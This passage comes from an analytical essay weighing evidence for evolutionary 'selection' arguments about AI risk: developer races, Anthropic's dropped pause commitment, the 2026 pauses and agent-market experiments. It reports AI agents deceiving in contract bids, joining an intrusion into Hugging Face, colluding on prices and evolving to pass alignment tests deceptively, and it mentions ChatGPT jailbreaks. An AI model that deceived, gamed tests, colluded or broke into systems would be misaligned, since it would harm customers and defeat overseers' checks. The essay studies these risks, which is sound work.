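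Two other parts of the reply should not change anyone's credence much. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which concerns what to do about an uncertain danger. It can justify acting on a credence of 10%, but it is not a reason to raise that credence. They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. But they had read his paper and drew on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

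### Whether the owners would lose control too

The institution version doesn't require any AI system to be selfish, so dogs and feral software have little bearing on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence once economies and states stop needing them. A critic can accept much of this and still doubt the conclusion. If machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the machines' human owners still receive the income, provided that AI systems do what those owners want. Most people could then lose nearly all their influence while a few gain an enormous amount.

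Much the same applies to the state. Even a government that can ignore its citizens has leaders, who would still hold formal authority and could ask an honest AI adviser where their policies were leading. There may be only a few dozen such people in the countries and companies that matter most. It is hard to see why so small a group would keep competing until they themselves had lost everything, when they could negotiate. Culture poses a similar difficulty because, even if AI systems wrote most books and films, people with money would still decide which ones to pay for.

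The institution version therefore seems to need some misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursue something other than what their owners want. Even without plotting, it would be enough if the systems did well on tasks that people can check but served people badly elsewhere, and competition forced everyone to rely on them anyway. Without misalignment, power would more likely end up with a few humans. That would harm most people, but it is not the loss of control by humanity as a whole that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

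Part of their existing answer is that competition constrains owners too. Rivals may also be unable to verify each other's promises, because properly inspecting an AI would reveal its owner's secrets. And powerful people often prefer flattering advisers, so companies may have little reason to sell them honest ones. These difficulties could keep a few dozen leaders from coordinating, but it is less clear that they would, because the leaders would have more reason to stop as their own losses came closer.

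The rentier state, which Kulveit and colleagues use as their nearest precedent, fits the critic's view better, because oil money leaves the rulers in place. Better evidence for the full argument would be an owner or head of government who had the formal authority to stop the harm and lost their position by trying.

### A table of possible observations

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter on the *Evolvable AI* paper, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. People deciding whether to believe the selection argument have a similar problem. The table below lists some observations that would bear on the argument, with a rough likelihood ratio for each. The ratios are guesses meant to show relative sizes, and readers who disagree can substitute their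 own.

The argument is easier to weaken than to support, because confirming one premise should raise belief in it only by a limited amount. Suppose a credence of 10% comes from three independent premises, each with a probability of about 46%. An observation that proved one of them would raise the credence only to about 22%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.5, because the other two would still be uncertain. An observation that disproved one premise would take the credence to zero.

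| Possible observation | What it tests | Likelihood ratio | Credence moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates | Lewontin conditions only | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| A company drops a safety check soon after a rival does | Failure of coordination | 1.3 | 13% |
| Lax agents keep winning users from strict agents of equal price and ability | Strength of selection | 2 | 18% |
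| In repeated contests, the agents that spread fastest also do the most harm to outsiders, without instructions to do so | Link between spreading and harm | 2 | 18% |
| The owners of an AI-run company try to end a harmful practice and lose the company to rivals that continue it | Failure of coordination | 2 | 18% |
| AI copies vary and spread for months outside human control, and those that evade removal multiply | Strength of selection | 2.2 | 20% |
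| Developers train a harmful trait out of a product, and customers' choices bring it back within a few releases | Strength of selection and link to harm | 3 | 25% |
| Wages collapse in a democracy, but voters still obtain incomes and remove governments | Link to harm, in the institution version | 0.6 | 6% |
| Customers abandon suppliers whose agents harm outsiders, without any law to make them | Link between spreading and harm | 0.5 | 5% |
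| Harmful traits become rarer with each release as competition grows, in tests that the systems cannot recognise | Strength of selection | 0.4 | 4% |
| Rival companies or states accept a costly limit, allow inspections and keep to it for years | Failure of coordination | 0.4 | 4% |
| One developer gains a lasting lead and its competitors give up | Whether competition continues | 0.3 | 3% |

The dropped safety check gets a low ratio because companies drop checks for many reasons, including that a check was useless. Internal records would justify a higher ratio if they showed that managers wanted to keep the check and dropped it only because of the rival. The observation in the last row would do little to reassure anyone who also fears a sudden takeover, because the argument for that fear starts with a single dominant developer.

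Anybody who would raise their credence after a positive result also has to lower it after a negative one. If the harmful result in the contests among agents has a 60% chance of appearing when the selection argument is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the ratio is 2, as in the table. If researchers run the contests and the harmful result does not appear, the ratio is 40% divided by 70%, or about 0.57, and a credence of 10% should fall to 6%.

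Multiplying the ratios of observations that test the same premise would also be a mistake. Lax agents winning users and feral copies multiplying both suggest that selection is strong. The product of their ratios, 4.4, would raise a credence from 10% to 33%, but even certainty that selection is strong would justify only 22%.

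## Evidence that developers compete and fail to hold back

Selection has little effect if one developer is far ahead of the rest, or if developers slow down whenever they see danger. The agent version therefore requires that several AI developers keep pace with one another and that their rivalry overrides their caution. It helps to sort the evidence on both conditions by whether it appeared before or after Hendrycks's paper (March 2023) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025).

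### From Deep Blue to ChatGPT

The section "Competition Has Been Eroding Safety" in Hendrycks's paper is a short history of what AI developers have given up. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching some 200 million moves a second, following explicit rules that people could inspect. During the 2010s the leading programs came to rely on deep learning, in which a system works out its own methods from data or practice. AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess, played against itself, and was beating typical human players within two hours. It could also learn Go, whereas Deep Blue could play only chess. But people could no longer see clearly why the program chose a move.

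Large language models picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, but within days of its release users had found ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks, and got it to explain how to build a bomb and hotwire a car. Hendrycks concludes that people voluntarily gave up control because they were competing to produce the most impressive models.

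The history is good evidence that AI systems became harder to understand and control, but much weaker evidence that competition was the cause. Deep learning worked far better than hand-written rules, so a developer with no rivals would have had the same reason to adopt it. ChatGPT did not displace a more transparent chatbot, because nobody knew how to build one, and Hendrycks himself thinks an older kind of program could hardly have done what language models do. In a clear case of competition eroding safety, a developer would have a safer method, want to use it, and give it up because a rival had not used it.

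Hendrycks could reply that selection can happen even if developers don't want to hold back. Researchers copied whatever technique performed best, and its transparency made little difference to how widely it spread. That is a fair description, but it would also be true if AI turned out to be safe, so it is only very weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

The jailbreaks are similarly weak evidence. They show that OpenAI released a safeguard that didn't work well, but it might have done the same without any competitors. OpenAI had also added refusals that some users didn't want, which is some evidence against a steady decline in safety.

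All of this evidence was public by March 2023, and most of it had been for years. People in the field knew about Deep Blue and deep learning during the decade when they paid little attention to selection arguments. Only the jailbreaks were new, at about four months old, so the rest could change minds only by being used in a new argument.

### The race after ChatGPT

Better evidence was appearing as Hendrycks finished the paper. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine the next day. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released its first Claude model. The Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later. He mentions none of these launches in his passage on eroding safety.

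*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023) supplied some of the missing evidence. It quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said at the launch of Bing's chatbot, "A race starts today... we're going to move fast." Within weeks, the chatbot had threatened users. The paper also quotes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about problems that the company could fix later.

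This is stronger evidence than the Deep Blue story because an executive gives the need for speed as a reason to put off repairs. It's unclear from the quotation which repairs he meant, though, and software companies routinely release unfinished products, most of whose faults can wait. The launches and Nadella's remark were public by March 2023. The email was internal, but somebody disclosed it, and it was in print by June.

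Hendrycks and colleagues add industrial disasters that were public knowledge before 2022. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and produce the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a petrol tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, introduced a flight-control system it had not tested adequately, and two crashes killed 346 people. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, cut spending on maintenance and training as its profits fell, and in 1984 a gas leak there killed thousands.

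The Boeing case is a useful answer to Boudry and Friederich, who pointed to aviation as an industry in which hard competition and improving safety go together. Aviation is becoming safer overall because crashes are conspicuous and regulators respond to them, but competition can still produce a dangerous aircraft. The three disasters were chosen to illustrate a danger, so they cannot show how often competition overrides safety.

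### How close the contest is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it published a count of how often the top-scoring model had changed. GPT-4 led for 352 days from 14 March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models then led in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

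These figures overstate how often companies overtake one another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and another OpenAI model, o1, then led for 98 more, so the company kept the lead for over six months. OpenAI made five of the six models with the longest leads. Those five led for a total of 665 days, more than half of the period since GPT-4's release.

Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. If it counted only significant changes, several of the leads would be longer. But the small margins suggest that the leading companies are close together. In the June data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a confidence interval more than ten points wide. Models from Google and Meta scored about 155.

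The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that the count may reflect either an exceptional model that rivals needed a long time to match or much fiercer competition since. Both may be true. But if GPT-4 was exceptional, another such model could give its developer a long lead, and that developer's choices would again matter more than the race.

Hendrycks's paper came out about two weeks into OpenAI's lead, the longest on record. Many companies were launching chatbots, but none surpassed OpenAI's best model for the next eleven months. By January 2025 this had changed, and informed readers could see it. Fortune (2024) reported in October that an annual industry survey by the investor Nathan Benaich had found that OpenAI's once commanding lead had largely eroded within a year. Epoch AI's count came much later, but at least four of the changes it records happened before *Gradual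 Disempowerment* appeared.

Open-weight models matter here even if they never take the lead, because anyone can download and alter them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they trail the leading models by an average of four months. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no leading model had been significantly better. The average gap rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

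The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Competition between countries is less close. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

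A developer that stopped work for six months might therefore find that anyone could download a model about as good as its best. That is a strong reason not to stop alone. But Epoch AI measured the lag while the leaders were still advancing. Followers can learn from published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so they might slow down too if the leaders paused. The lag shows roughly how close the followers are, but not how fast they would advance on their own.

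### A safety policy that depends on rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues use a military example to explain why a developer in a close race might carry on even if it judged its next system too dangerous. If leaders believe that automating their weapons carries a 10% risk of human extinction, and that refusing carries a 99% risk of losing a war, they might rationally choose to automate.

The choice depends on how bad defeat would be. Give extinction a value of 0 and victory a value of 1, and let d be the value of a defeat that people survive. If automating brings victory whenever it does not bring extinction, it has an expected value of 0.9. Refusing has an expected value of 0.99d + 0.01. The leaders will automate if:

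0.9 > 0.99d + 0.01, which means d < 0.9 (approximately)

Leaders who think defeat is 85% as good as victory would still run a 10% risk of killing everyone.

For most companies d should be close to 1. Executives who lose a market to a competitor can still expect a comfortable life, so they have little reason to risk extinction to win. The exception is a company that thinks its rivals are reckless. It expects their victory to endanger everyone, including itself, so it places a low value on defeat and keeps racing.

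Anthropic reasons in roughly this way. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. If a model was going to cross a threshold before Anthropic had adequate safeguards, the company would pause the model's development and release.

Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy and start a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. A company may exaggerate its own influence, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted such a framework. This is evidence against the premise that rivalry overrides caution, and some of it was available before January 2025. The evidence is fairly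 weak, because a promise about future models requires little of a company until those models arrive, and Anthropic says that the safeguards it did activate, in May 2025, came at reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. That commitment had never been quite unconditional, though many people had taken it to be. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

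Williams and Freund describe version 3.0 as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. It had committed to protecting against theft by foreign governments, but now makes this a recommendation to the whole industry. It also no longer promises to explain how it has made the risks acceptable once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new threshold is much higher, a model that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one, and even then Anthropic only recommends that the industry make a full argument for safety.

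Competition is prominent in the explanations. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which a company that slows down alone falls behind and less responsible developers take the lead. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made similar remarks, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

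Anthropic had other reasons too. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The research organisation RAND judged that nobody could currently meet one of the security standards Anthropic might have needed. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. These problems would exist in a less competitive industry, although there would be less pressure to put off a pause. A company that simply wanted to keep selling would also find it convenient to blame its rivals.

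Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that it has not lowered any existing safeguard. It gave up a promise about the future. Still, Anthropic said that it wanted stricter limits for everyone but would not keep to them alone, which is close to what the selection argument predicts. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable, which would raise a credence from 10% to 14%.

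The change could make the industry's standards looser or stricter, depending on what other companies copy. Williams and Freund fear that some will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, provided the cost is similar.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, the evidence began to suggest that developers could hold back. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after incidents involving AI agents. Staff and executives called for the industry to pace itself, and a voluntary White House accord followed.

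These events refute the extreme form of the premise, that no developer in a close race ever slows down. Hendrycks makes the weaker claim that competitive pressure wins over time, which is compatible with a pause of some weeks. Suppose a temporary pause after a serious incident has a 60% chance of happening if rivalry generally overrides caution and an 80% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so such a pause should lower a 10% credence in the selection argument to about 8%. The drop would be slightly smaller if the argument could survive without this premise. A long pause that a company kept up while its competitors pulled ahead would be much stronger evidence against the premise. On Epoch AI's figures, a leader that stops for seven weeks risks losing about one typical stint in the lead.

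Temporary caution can have lasting effects, as in the earlier market of strict and lax agents. With a 10% copying advantage for lax agents and a 5% correction rate, the lax share settles at 45%. If an incident frightens developers into converting 20% of lax copies to strict ones in each of the next five rounds, the lax share falls to 20%. After developers return to the 5% rate, the share takes another 20 rounds to reach 30%, so occasional alarming incidents could keep it well below 45%.

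That result assumes that developers use the pause to correct their systems. If they stop training and later resume with the same methods, they halt both selection and correction, so the lax share does not change. What a developer changes during a pause is therefore more informative than how long the pause lasts.

The pauses also followed visible harm, as safety improvements in aviation often do. Many of the harms that selection arguments predict would occur without an incident. Users of a system that only appears useful would see no reason to complain, and if a government gradually comes to need its citizens less, there may never be a day when anybody thinks of pausing. Developers who react to accidents could still fail to react to these harms.

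The calls for pacing are harder to interpret, because someone caught in a race they dislike would make them too. An executive who asks everyone to slow down but hesitates to do so alone is behaving largely as the selection argument would lead us to expect. The calls would become evidence against the argument if they led to an agreement that constrained the companies. A new voluntary accord doesn't yet meet that standard, because companies might sign it intending to restrain themselves or hoping to avoid stricter rules, and signing doesn't show which.

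Little evidence is available on events since October 2026. In an undated forecast that mentions a newer Claude Fable 5.2 and rumours of an OpenAI model named GPT-6.2, FutureSearch describes an industry in which developers release models every two to six weeks and the leader often changes. If that is accurate, the pauses did not end the race. But FutureSearch relies partly on leaks and rumours, and also reports that developers are holding back stronger models for internal use, which they might do out of caution or for commercial advantage.

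### Which evidence came early enough

| Evidence | When outsiders could know it | What it could have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| The move from Deep Blue to deep learning | Years before 2022 | Hendrycks's paper, as old facts in a new argument |
| ChatGPT's jailbreaks | December 2022 | Hendrycks's paper, which cites them |
| Rival launches and Nadella's remark | February and March 2023 | The paper's last weeks of writing, and its readers |
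| Schillace's email | By June 2023 | Work from mid-2023 onwards |
| Companies copying Anthropic's first policy | From late 2023 | Work from 2024 onwards, as evidence against the premise |
| OpenAI's shrinking lead | During 2024 | *Gradual Disempowerment* and its readers |
| Epoch AI's estimates of the open-weight lag | October 2025 and May 2026 | Later opinion only |
| The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause | February 2026 | Later opinion only |
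| Epoch AI's full count of lead changes | July 2026 | Later opinion only |
| The pauses, the calls for pacing and the accord | August and September 2026 | Later opinion only |

The AI race of early 2023 is the most plausible cause of the renewed interest in selection arguments. It came at the right time and, unlike fast progress, is specifically relevant to selection. By June, Hendrycks and colleagues were using it as evidence in a paper that listed the AI race as one of four main sources of risk and included a section on evolution. The race may well have done more to make readers receptive than to prompt the March paper, which bases its argument on competition but doesn't mention the rival launches.

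OpenAI's lead shrank early enough to influence *Gradual Disempowerment*, but that paper's argument depends less on it. Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on competition among the companies and states that use AI. Those users would still compete if they all bought their systems from the same supplier, so most of the competitive pressure would remain even with a single dominant developer.

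## Evidence that competition favours harmful traits

A race between AI developers endangers people only if the traits that help a system win also hurt someone. If customers reward honest and careful systems, as Cowen expects they often will, more competition should produce more of them. Since late 2024, researchers have run experiments to test whether the traits that win are also harmful. Many of the results that appear to support the agent version instead show ordinary training towards a bad target, which is a different problem.

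Suppose a company trains its only chatbot to make as many sales as possible, and the chatbot learns to lie because lies sell. The company chose a bad target, and a monopolist with the same target would get the same result. Now suppose a hundred shops each use a chatbot that never learns, and some of the chatbots are more honest than others. Shops with poor sales replace their chatbot with a copy of a more successful neighbour's, and after a year most of the chatbots lie. Average honesty fell because less honest chatbots replaced more honest ones, even though no individual chatbot changed and no shop asked for one that lies. A field's average credence can rise in a similar way when newcomers arrive.

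The agent version predicts what happened to the hundred shops. The lone company can fix its problem by choosing a better target, but a shop that returns to an honest chatbot loses sales to the other shops. Training still matters to the argument because it produces the variants that market competition selects among. But an experiment showing only that bad targets produce bad behaviour would have the same result if the agent version were false.

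### Training for sales, votes and clicks

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the best-known experiment on competition and harm, and it is of the lone-company kind. El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each read two versions of every text and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both versions.

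The training made the models more persuasive. Trained models beat the originals in up to 57.5% of contests with this audience, and real people preferred one trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou also checked two models, each trained in two ways, for five kinds of harmful content. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 cases, although they had told the models to stay truthful.

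The headline figures make the trade-off look larger than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Even if all of those extra pitches had won their contests instead of half of them, they would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 percentage points by which Llama's win rate rose.

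So nearly all of the gain must have come from something other than the misrepresentation El and Zou could detect. A company could presumably remove the false claims and keep most of the extra sales. Qwen's results also suggest this, since one training method raised its misrepresentation rate by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but barely changed its sales.

The social media results were the most worrying and the least consistent. Qwen's posts contained disinformation 1.66% of the time before training and 4.79% afterwards. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method, although its posts also became more popular. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of by biography. Harmful content rose in 13 of the 20 cases and fell in seven. They conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation hold up, while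 the other effects depend on the audience.

El and Zou show that ordinary commercial training can produce somewhat more harmful model variants that nobody asked for. The training could count as selection among texts, since it keeps the popular ones and discards the rest. But El and Zou did not test whether a harmful model would win more customers than an equally well-trained honest one, so a market might either spread these variants or weed them out.

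*Evolving Deception* (March 2026) also uses the language of evolution for something closer to learning. AI agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. When the rules did not mention deception, the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 6% to 48%, while a measure of deception in its bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The agents do discover that deception helps them win contracts, which is one of the things Hendrycks fears. But a single agent with a gullible client could discover this too, and GPT-5's bids were already highly deceptive before it revised its instructions.

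In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that investigators also recorded agents that refused, held back, or helped others for no benefit, and it cautions that none of this establishes how the agents came to behave as they did. The intrusion would be evidence of selection if the intruders, or the methods that produced them, had spread faster than the agents that held back, but nobody has shown that this happened.

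### Two million models and their descendants

Hugging Face also holds the largest public record of AI systems descending from one another. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further for a new purpose) and then upload the result for others to modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these relationships among 1.86 million models. One family, descended from an IBM language model, had 147 members across five generations.

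The study compared the models' descriptions, such as licence, language and task, and did not test how the models behave. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, so traits persist, but about 15% of derivative models had a different licence from their parent and 23% had a different task. The changes were mostly in consistent directions. Licences became more permissive, language support shifted from many languages to mainly English, and documentation shrank to about half the length of the parent's.

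Two of these trends could weaken safeguards. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When people change the licence on a model derived from Gemma, they most often choose one with no such conditions, so the original developer's limits can disappear in a single round of copying.

But this is a change between parent and child, so the Price equation counts it as imperfect copying, not selection. Laufer and colleagues did not test whether loosely licensed or thinly documented models leave more descendants. Documentation may be thin simply because people who fine-tune a model quickly don't want to write much about it. The study confirms on a huge scale that open-weight models vary and resemble their parents, but few people doubted this, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence in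 the agent version.

In the hypothetical market of strict and lax agents, copying was exact unless developers corrected the lax ones, so any interference made the population safer. On Hugging Face, people who copy models often remove the original developer's restrictions, so interference can also make the population less safe.

### A market that rewards wrong answers

In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues published the cleanest test of selection itself, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They built markets of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, all the agents tried the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers, and each earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong.

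One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and were not told the payment rule or whether their answers were correct. They therefore could not plan, and neither could the model that reworded the prompts.

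Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines but fell to 10% in the market that charged for text, where prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" became dominant. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. They were still losing about 60 units a round on average, so they remained under pressure to write less.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewording a prompt, if it has any effect, tends to improve it. Selection in the market that charged for text was strong enough to overcome any such improvement.

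Accuracy fell in that market because writing cost money, and models get sums right more often when they work through them in writing. Mistakes themselves were not rewarded. Across all agents, accuracy and the amount of text had a correlation of 0.82. The surviving agents took their customers' money and gave wrong answers nine times out of ten, which Pilgrim and colleagues compare to selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense. The result also shows how a breeder who selects for one trait can end up with another.

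The market with fines is just as important, because there the same process made agents far more reliable, as Cowen would expect. Accuracy collapsed only when customers paid full price for every answer and never checked one. Such customers exist, since people often ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot verify, but the experiment does not show how common they are.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that writing less makes models less accurate. The collapse was therefore close to inevitable whether or not competition generally favours harm, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems generous enough. They also used only one model and one task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot run. Their agents never interacted, so the experiment leaves out the cheating and cooperation that Hendrycks writes about.

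### When generosity spreads and when it doesn't

An earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), did let agents interact. An agent could give up some of its resources, and the recipient would get twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the twelve agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations.

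Competition made some populations more generous. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed cooperation in three of five runs, while GPT-4o agents gave less and less in all five. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several runs cooperation started well and then collapsed. Small initial differences may have had a large effect on the outcome. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs.

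Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's resources. Populations of Claude agents became richer and hardly ever used the option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and made one another poorer.

The survival of the richer half is a form of selection, but it may not explain the trend, because new agents revised the strategies they had read. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias could account for some of the rise, and they had no control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used. The agents also knew that only the best performers would survive, so they could plan for it. Still, the result shows that competition does not always make AI agents selfish.

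Generosity between AI agents would not necessarily help people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents working for different firms might collude on prices. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two agents, which used it to coordinate their prices at their customers' expense.

Selfishness did much better when groups were large and anonymous. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models had written strategies for three games in advance. In the public goods game, players can pay into a pot that doubles and is then shared equally. In the collective risk game, disaster strikes unless half the group contributes. In the common pool game, a resource such as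 a forest collapses if players take too much. After each round of games, users compared their results with a random peer's and tended to copy the peer's choice if it had earned more.

| Game | Players per group | Users choosing the collective attitude at the end | Welfare (0% is the worst possible total, 100% the best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
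| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

The public goods game shows why group size matters. In a group of n players, a player who contributes one unit to the pot gets back 2/n units. With four players, the contributor gets back half a unit and loses the other half. With 64 players, the contributor gets back about 0.03 units and loses almost the whole unit.

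Chance also helps small groups. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, who then earn so much that others copy them. For groups of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

This is selection among varying systems, because users change the mix of strategies by copying one another, while each strategy stays as its model wrote it. Selfish strategies were available from the start, so the experiment shows how selfishness spreads but not how it arises. Game theorists have long known that cooperation is fragile in large anonymous groups whose members cannot talk, punish or exclude anyone, whether the players are people or programs. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend reputations, communication and limits on what agents may do. The users in the experiment got the selfish agents they asked for and still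 became poorer. This result is closer to the institution version of the argument, in which competition traps the owners as well.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks between agents vanished when all of them survived but had to compete to reproduce. This is weaker evidence that competition favours peace than it appears, because the agents were drawing on what their underlying model had learned from human writing and did not inherit peacefulness from successful parents. The result is therefore not direct evidence against the agent version of the selection argument, just as El and Zou's experiment is not direct support for it.

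*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates populations of AI systems under selection by alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers want. Most populations ended up with deceptive models that scored highly but had little real value. No single safeguard prevented this without greatly reducing performance, although a combination of safeguards improved all the measures. The simulation is a step towards the formal model that Cowen asked for, and it illustrates how tests could select for systems that merely pass them. Its results depend on assumptions about how models reproduce and hold beliefs, so it cannot show that real systems are evolving in the same way.

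### Young workers and the institution version

The institution version predicts that firms and states will come to need people less, which employment data might show. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study of US employment by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing, so the study does not show a general fall in the need for workers. The decline among the young is consistent with employers handing junior work to AI. It could also reflect higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring if these affected the same occupations, and a relative decline can appear because employment in the comparison group grew faster. Even if AI caused the entire decline, it would remain unclear whether the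 young people had found other work, and whether firms and governments had become less responsive to the public. A sustained fall in labour's share of national income, followed by governments ignoring voters without consequences, would be much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues predict. The youth figures alone justify a likelihood ratio only slightly above one.

### Experiments that followed the argument

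The earliest of these experiments, by Vallinder and Hughes, came out in December 2024, 21 months after Hendrycks published his paper and a month before *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its results were mixed and gave little reason for alarm. The Hugging Face study and *Moloch's Bargain* followed in August and October 2025, and the other experiments in 2026. None of them can have started the revival, and those from 2025 onwards can have influenced only its later stages.

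In the early 1990s, self-copying programs in the Tierra simulation evolved into parasites, which demonstrated that blind selection can produce harmful software. Selection arguments nevertheless remained marginal in the 2010s, so this demonstration was not enough to give them standing.

The argument seems to have influenced the experiments more than the experiments influenced the argument. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Hendrycks, complain that warnings about AI evolution are "largely made in the abstract", and offer their market as a concrete example. El and Zou took the name Moloch from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about destructive competition. The experiments also needed models that could follow instructions and write strategies, and by 2024 such models were cheap enough for Vallinder and Hughes to run ten generations of Claude agents for about ten dollars.

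Because of these experiments, the argument is somewhat better supported than it was in 2023. A sceptic could then doubt that selection would noticeably affect agents built from language models, but in a simulated market it has since had a large effect within 25 rounds. The results suggest that harmful traits spread when whoever decides what to copy does not notice the harm or does not bear the consequences. When mistakes carried a fine, or when agents could see how others had behaved, selection sometimes produced better behaviour. Researchers set the rules in every case, so the experiments cannot show how often real markets meet the conditions under which harmful traits spread.

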